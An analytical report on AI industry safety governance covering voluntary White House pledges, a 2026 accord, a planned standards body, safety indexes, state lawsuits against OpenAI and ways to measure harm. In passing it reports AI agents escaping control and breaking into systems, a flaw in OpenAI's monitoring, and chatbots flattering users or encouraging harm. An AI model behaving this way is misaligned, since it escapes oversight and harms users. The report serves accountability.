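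The comparison is a little unfair to invited advisers, because some of their successes are invisible. If a union persuades engineers to drop a plan for monitoring workers' moods, there is no product or scandal for the public to notice. Companies could fix this with a public log of each recommendation, their response and the reason. For example, an entry might record that teenagers asked for a chatbot that never claims to miss its user, and that the company agreed for under-16s but refused for adults. Advisers could then also see whether their advice was having any effect.

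### From the 2023 pledges to the 2026 accord

In voluntary pledges to governments, companies also accept outside scrutiny in principle before anyone settles the details. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House security testing partly by independent experts, ways to report vulnerabilities, watermarks for AI-generated content, and public reports on flaws and risks, including effects on fairness and bias.

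The Associated Press article *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023) noted that the companies' voluntary pledges did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House presented the pledges as a way to address risks immediately while it pushed Congress for laws. James Steyer, who runs the nonprofit Common Sense Media, doubted that technology companies would keep a voluntary pledge to act responsibly and support strong regulation.

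Three years later Congress had still not passed such a law, and the White House turned to pledges again. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX.

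The text of Trump's AI deal is under 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The companies agreed to put strong internal controls in place for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to make sure their models do not unexpectedly hack into other systems. They also agreed to have an independent external auditor assess the controls and a committee of each company's board review the results.

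The accord is narrower than the 2023 pledges, which covered fairness and watermarks as well as severe risks, but it goes further on corporate structure by giving the auditor and the board specific jobs. It also covers a different group of companies. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly wrote the draft (Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*). So Microsoft has no duties under the accord, although its programme is one of the two that outsiders know best.

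Nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump considered it morally binding and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. The accord's text allows that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

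The September text had no dates. Officials from the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on some dates. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, bring in an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for technical controls |
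| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene independent directors to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

As of 6 December the commitments were still voluntary, and the auditors had no deadline. The list also gives no date for publishing their findings.

Oddly, each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards the auditor would check. An auditor who arrives early could help expose gaps in those standards. But a company that has to hire one within four weeks, over Christmas, is likely to choose a firm it already knows.

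Some of the commitments will change little, since OpenAI already has a board committee that can delay a release and staff who monitor model safety. Google may have more to do, because its AGI Futures Council includes senior managers as well as board members, and a committee that includes company managers would hardly count as independent. The last commitment is the weakest. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as promising only that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet.

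### A standards body without a government

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a separate plan for a body that would write common standards. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) traces the public proposal to 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already discussing a standards body when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for developers to coordinate on testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on the body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI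 standards body* (2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted the government involved. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, opposed it. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before it stepped in further. This account comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, as summarised by 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

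SAFA plans to support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and certify auditors. Certifying auditors could make the September accord more useful, because each company now decides for itself who is qualified to audit it.

Several important matters were still open when the plan became public:

- **Testing.** The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for all the tests that frontier models need, but the two bodies could also end up repeating each other's work.
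- **Scope.** Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face the first assessments, though they might if their models reached a threshold that SAFA would set.
- **Leadership.** Candidates for senior roles included Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser and venture capitalist, Arati Prabhakar, who headed the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes. The group had not formally approached everyone on its list.
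- **Enforcement.** The plan did not specify what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that in September the companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had not announced a launch by early December.

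A version of SAFA without the government would lack the compulsory membership and public supervisor that FINRA has. FINRA is a private organisation that oversees US brokerage firms, and its members fund it. Most firms that sell securities to the public must join by law, and FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. Without compulsory membership, a developer that disliked a SAFA rule could leave, and the remaining members would then have a reason to soften the rule to get it back.

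Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating another organisation. The Forum already has a similar purpose to SAFA and some of the same members. SAFA would be a real advance if it certified auditors and published incident rules that were inconvenient for its founders.

### Whether companies should write the rules

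The common objection to all these bodies is that developers write rules to suit themselves. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) offers a good way to test this, because it compares the main policy statements of five companies. The table gives the positions that matter most for standards. Microsoft's statement dates from 2023.

| Company | Who could hold back a model | Outside checks |
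|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency with the power to test models and block a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors, with random assignment |
| OpenAI | CAISI as the central testing body, with no position on whether it could halt a release | Independent audits in every state law |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to a new body that industry funds and government supervises | Annual audits by established firms, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
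| Microsoft | A new regulator that licenses models and the data centres that train them | Outside testing as part of licensing |
| Meta | No review before release; the government sees partly trained models instead | No mention of external audits |

Most of these positions suit the company that holds them. Google proposes audits that would begin by checking whether a company followed its own rules, but would not assess the rules themselves. Microsoft proposes licences for data centres, and a company that already runs many of them could handle the paperwork more easily than a newcomer. Zuckerberg argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed by even a month, which is also the argument one would expect from a company that wants to release its models quickly.

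Anthropic's position is harder to explain by self-interest alone, since the agency it wants could block Anthropic's models. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it did not want to stop alone, and a regulator that could stop every developer would solve that problem. A proposal can be good policy even if it serves the company making it, so it is better to judge each proposal by what it would prevent than by whether the company benefits.

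The five companies disagree over whether a government may block a release, so their interests are not identical. The greater danger in a joint standard may therefore be that they settle on whatever the least willing member accepts, rather than that they conspire. The September accord somewhat fits this pattern. Four of the five signed it, including Meta, whose policy statement does not mention external audits. The terms they could all accept let signatories choose their own auditor and set no deadline for the report.

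Smaller competitors also worry that expensive rules will protect the largest firms, a concern that was already common in 2023. If a standard required $5 million of testing for each new model, that would be 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $50 billion, but half for a start-up with $10 million. The burden would be fairer if the tests depended on what a model can do, so that a small company with a weak model paid little. But a small company whose model can help make a nerve agent should have to pay for the tests, even if it struggles to afford them.

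The developers' best reply is that their engineers know how a model was trained, how it fails and which tests it has learned to recognise. Officials who wrote a testing standard without them might well have repeated Anthropic's mistake of relying on a sentence in the instructions to keep an agent off the internet. The members of SAFA's working group who doubt that CAISI has enough resources also have a point, since a test designed by an understaffed agency could give false comfort.

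However, part of that knowledge comes from access that the companies control. METR and Redwood Research found a serious flaw in OpenAI's monitoring after OpenAI gave them access. If outsiders seem to know too little, one option is to give them more access instead of reducing their authority.

The reply also covers only some of the decisions that go into a standard. Engineers at a developer may know best how to measure how often an email agent leaks private messages, but they have no special knowledge of how many leaks a year the public should tolerate, and their employer would obviously prefer a higher limit. It would be sensible for companies to help design the tests and for people who do not profit from the launch to set the pass mark.

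Several safeguards could support that division, though each has a cost.

**Open membership** lets smaller developers, customers and civil society groups join a standards group, but it does not guarantee them any influence. A group may hold 40 technical meetings a year, and a large company can send a full-time engineer to all of them while a children's charity sends a volunteer to three. The charity will then vote on drafts that other people wrote. Paying such organisations to take part would help more than membership alone.

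Public funding would let testers criticise a developer without risking their income, but it would expose them to political pressure. The White House has told NIST to remove subjects from its risk framework, and a publicly funded tester could receive similar instructions about which harms to measure. A fixed multi-year budget and a duty to publish results would give testers some protection.

**A common fund with random assignment** is a compromise between the two, and resembles Anthropic's proposal for assessors. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year into a fund, an independent body could spend $50 million on assessments and choose the assessor for each model by lot. Assessors would then not lose future work by writing a harsh report. But the lottery needs enough qualified assessors. If only three organisations can competently test a frontier model for deception, every developer will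 know all three well and will probably be trying to hire their staff.

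## Judging whether a programme reduces harm

Even with full access to a developer, an assessor still has to decide what to measure. Harm is harder to count than the work done to prevent it, so companies mostly publish figures about that work.

| Measure | What it counts | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Work that staff did | Microsoft's nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews in a year | A review that approves everything counts as much as one that finds a serious fault |
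| Output | What the work changed | Launches delayed, flaws fixed | A trivial fix counts as much as an important one |
| Outcome | Harm to people | Dangerous diet advice per million conversations with teenagers | Most harm goes unseen, and something other than the programme may have changed it |

A programme can become more active while protecting people less well. For example, a company that doubles its launches and spends half as long on each review can report twice as many reviews. Something similar may be happening across the industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organisations have responsible AI policies, but that responsible AI work is not keeping pace with how fast companies deploy AI.

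Output measures are more informative, because a changed launch shows that the developer acted on the review. But the value of a fix depends on how many people would have encountered the fault and how badly it would have harmed them. Fixing fifty faults in a feature that hardly anyone uses may prevent less harm than improving one answer about mixing painkillers with alcohol.

### What a rise in reported incidents can mean

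Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and its developer records 200 harmful incidents in a year. The next year it has 20 million users and the developer records 600. A newspaper could truthfully report that incidents had tripled.

User growth explains part of the rise, but reports per million users also rose by half, from 20 to 30. Whether users are worse off depends on what share of incidents the developer detected each year. If it detected 10% in the first year, the true rate was 200 incidents per million users. The table shows what the 600 reports would imply about the true rate in the second year at different detection rates.

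| Share of incidents detected | True number of incidents | Incidents per million users | Change in harm per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,000 | 300 | Up 50% |
| 15% | 4,000 | 200 | None |
| 20% | 3,000 | 150 | Down 25% |

A developer that made its report button easier to find could receive three times as many reports even as its users became safer. It could also lower the number of reports by hiding the button, without reducing harm.

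The developer can estimate its detection rate by comparing two sources. Suppose users reported 500 of the 600 known incidents and automated monitors found 120, with 20 found by both. Users therefore reported one in six of the incidents that the monitors found. If they reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 3,000 in total, and the developer detected about 20% of them.

This estimate depends on the two sources finding incidents independently. If both mostly catch the obvious cases, they will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. With only 20 incidents in common, chance alone could also make the estimate wrong by a fifth or more.

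An average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose a product has 20 million users, one million of them teenagers, and both adults and teenagers experience 150 incidents per million users. A year later the rate has fallen to 100 for adults and risen to 400 for teenagers. The overall rate is now 115, so the developer could announce an improvement of nearly a quarter even though the product has become much more dangerous for teenagers.

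### Grades in the AI Safety Index

Outsiders rarely get figures like these, so they mostly assess what companies publish. For the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. They used public material up to 3 June, such as model cards and research papers, and the companies' answers to a survey about less visible matters, such as whistleblower protection. Each expert graded each company from A to F in each domain, deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

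No company scored above a C+ in the 2026 AI Safety Index, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts who graded the companies did not assess Microsoft.

The highest grade in any domain was a B+, for information sharing. The highest for current harms was a B-, and no company got above a C- for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling far more powerful AI.

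The experts' advice is more useful than the grades. The experts want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google can halt a deployment without senior executives' agreement, although Google describes its launch forums at length.

OpenAI ranked first in the index for risk assessment because of its broad evaluations and its work with outside testers. But OpenAI's staff had noticed the first warning signs of the Hugging Face break-in in May, while the experts were still collecting evidence for the index. The experts could not have learned about the weakness in the test environments from public documents. They did advise OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before staff used its models widely.

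Alibaba Cloud, by contrast, did better on safety benchmarks than the experts expected, although it has published no safety framework. Good documents and safe behaviour evidently do not always go together. However, eWeek cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between Bs and Ds. Several of the experts campaign on AI risk. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, which advocates regulation, and David Krueger started a well-known public statement on AI risk. They know the subject well, but they may give more weight to catastrophic risks than a hospital choosing a chatbot would.

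### Scores for the White House commitments

A narrower approach is to check whether companies did what they promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the seven original signatories and nine later ones on their 2023 commitments. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator.

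The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The averages for individual commitments varied even more than the company scores.

| Commitment | Average score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and pictures | 92% | Companies that make neither passed automatically; the eight that do averaged 84% |
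| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Small gaps between companies' scores mean little. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76% of them, where coin tosses would have produced agreement on about half. They settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. OpenAI leads Google by only two indicators out of 30, so a few different judgements could have reversed their order.

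One indicator concerns the authority of trust and safety teams. Only Google and the start-up Inflection earned the point, because they had documented that these teams assess products before launch and can act against malicious users. Microsoft did not earn it because the researchers found no adequate public evidence of its reviewers' resources or authority, which does not show that the reviewers are weak.

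Wang and colleagues accept much of this objection to the method. The companies promised to do these things but, apart from the commitment on public reporting, did not promise to publish proof. They may also have good reasons not to, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief, and information shared with a government may be confidential.

Scores based on public disclosures can miss testing that a company has done. Anyone who scored Google in April 2025 would have underestimated its testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google had not yet named the UK AI Security Institute as a tester. Google could have avoided this by naming the institute at the time. Some companies earned points for describing how they protect their model weights, so the need for secrecy only partly excuses those that did not.

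The method can also score companies too generously. Meta earned the point for child protection because it had partnerships with two child-safety organisations. Wang and colleagues gave credit for such steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them, and they note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Eight months after their cut-off date, Reuters revealed the rules that let Meta's chatbots flirt with children.

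A high score also does not show that the pledge changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that future pledges require companies to report what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify which actions they would not have taken without the pledge.

### What the states allege against OpenAI

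Courts can force a company to hand over records it would never publish. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own state court. They coordinated the suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* that the states rely mainly on consumer protection law and also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health.

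The central allegation is that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe without good grounds, when it was in fact harmful. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, set out the main claims:

- **Harm to users:** ChatGPT allegedly encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.
- **A façade of safety:** the states argue that OpenAI's nonprofit origins, the age rating of its app and a pledge to spend more computing power on safety research gave false reassurance. They allege that OpenAI did not fulfil the pledge.
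- **Too little testing:** OpenAI allegedly hurried from one release to the next despite warnings from whistleblowers.
- **Manipulation:** the states present flattery and imitation of human emotion as ways to make users dependent.
- **Children's data:** OpenAI allegedly collected it without proper consent or adequate checks on age.

The eight U.S. states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some also want to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

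*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. The company acknowledged that no system can be perfect, pointed to its parental controls and break reminders, and offered to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the suits may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a teen version of ChatGPT with stronger protections. That timing may help OpenAI, but the states doubt that the current product is any safer. A week before the suits, Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, reported that some of the new protections did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers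 a safe product.

No court has ruled on these allegations. The complaints are poor evidence of how common harm is, because they describe some of the worst cases, and a product with hundreds of millions of users could produce terrible cases even if it rarely caused harm. But the consumer protection claims depend largely on whether OpenAI misled people, and a company can mislead people even if its product is no more harmful than its competitors' products.

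California's suit of November 2026 bears more directly on whether internal rules work. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while breaking its own policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, Wall Street Journal, 2026). Such an improvement would matter for future risk, but it would not show that the earlier assurances were true.

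These cases could produce better evidence than any index because lawyers can compare a company's public claims with its test results and internal messages, but a settlement might prevent that. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every state over its social networks for $18 billion, which ended a trial and led to stronger child-safety measures. A similar settlement with OpenAI might protect teenagers sooner but leave the public without a ruling on what the company knew.

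### The charge that programmes protect reputation

Some critics think that responsible AI programmes mainly make companies look careful. The states' allegation of a façade is one version of this criticism. The AI Safety Index supports a milder version, since its reviewers found a gap between reassuring public statements and commercial conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping their promises to pause. If a company drops such a promise when keeping it would hurt its business, the promise has helped its reputation more than it has improved safety.

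Defenders can point to products that were changed or stopped as evidence that these programmes do more than produce reports. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that produced flattering responses, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Microsoft made its image filters stricter for pictures of children and accepted that they would also block more harmless pictures.

The cases show that the programmes have some effect, but not why the companies acted. A company that cared only about its reputation would also withdraw a chatbot that was attracting ridicule. Users benefit from the withdrawal whatever the motive, but a programme driven by fear of bad publicity will neglect harms that journalists are unlikely to notice, and may weaken when public attention moves elsewhere.

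How a company treats less visible harms is good evidence of whether it is protecting more than its image. A chatbot that gives wrong drug doses in its Swahili answers to a few thousand people may never make the news in California. If the company looks for such faults and delays a launch to fix them, it probably cares about more than publicity.

The timing of a decision also helps in judging a programme. A costly refusal in a year without embarrassing incidents would be more convincing than the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which followed a summer of them. Disclosing a serious fault that no outsider could have found would also be more convincing. Anthropic's report on its own models' break-ins came close to this, although OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident just before.

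The most direct evidence would be a measured fall in harm that the programme caused. A company could introduce a new self-harm safeguard in ten randomly chosen countries in March and in ten others in May. Each month, reviewers who did not know which countries had the safeguard would read a random sample of conversations. Suppose both groups start at 40 harmful replies per million conversations, and in April the rate is 22 with the safeguard and 38 without it. The second group's fall of two probably has some other cause, such as a better underlying model, which leaves a reduction of about 16 per million attributable to the safeguard.

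Delaying a safeguard leaves some users less protected for two months, which would be wrong if the company already knew the safeguard worked. But companies often release features country by country anyway, and they could learn much more from these releases if they chose the order of countries at random.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor with a few weeks and access to internal records could start with these questions.

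| Question | Record that would answer it | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which launches did reviewers change, delay or refuse last year, and why? | Decision log of the launch review | A total number of reviews |
| Who can stop a launch, and when did somebody last overrule them? | The reviewers' written powers and the minutes of disputed cases | The name of a committee without its powers |
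| Did anyone change a pass mark after seeing the results? | Dated test plans and their earlier versions | A pass mark with no date |
| How often does serious harm occur, and how much of it does the company miss? | Audits of randomly chosen conversations, by age group and language | A count of user complaints |
| How long did serious faults last after the first report? | Incident records, including reports that staff closed without action | An average that starts when engineers confirmed the fault |
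| Which controls apply before launch, during research and staff use? | Monitoring logs and records of escaped or halted agents | A policy that begins with the launch review |
| What risk did the company knowingly accept, and who signed for it? | Signed statements of residual risk | An assurance that safety is the top priority |

Asking the fifth question would have exposed the gap in Copilot's audit log. According to Zack Korman, the gap stayed open for a year after it was first reported.

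Records can be incomplete, so the assessor should also interview staff without their managers present. An engineer may remember a warning that nobody recorded in the decision log.

The assessor should choose which launches to examine, because a company that picks its own examples will pick its best ones. Suppose managers claim that reviewers make substantial changes to one launch in five. If that is true, 20 launches chosen at random should include about four with such changes, and there is only about a 1% chance that they include none.
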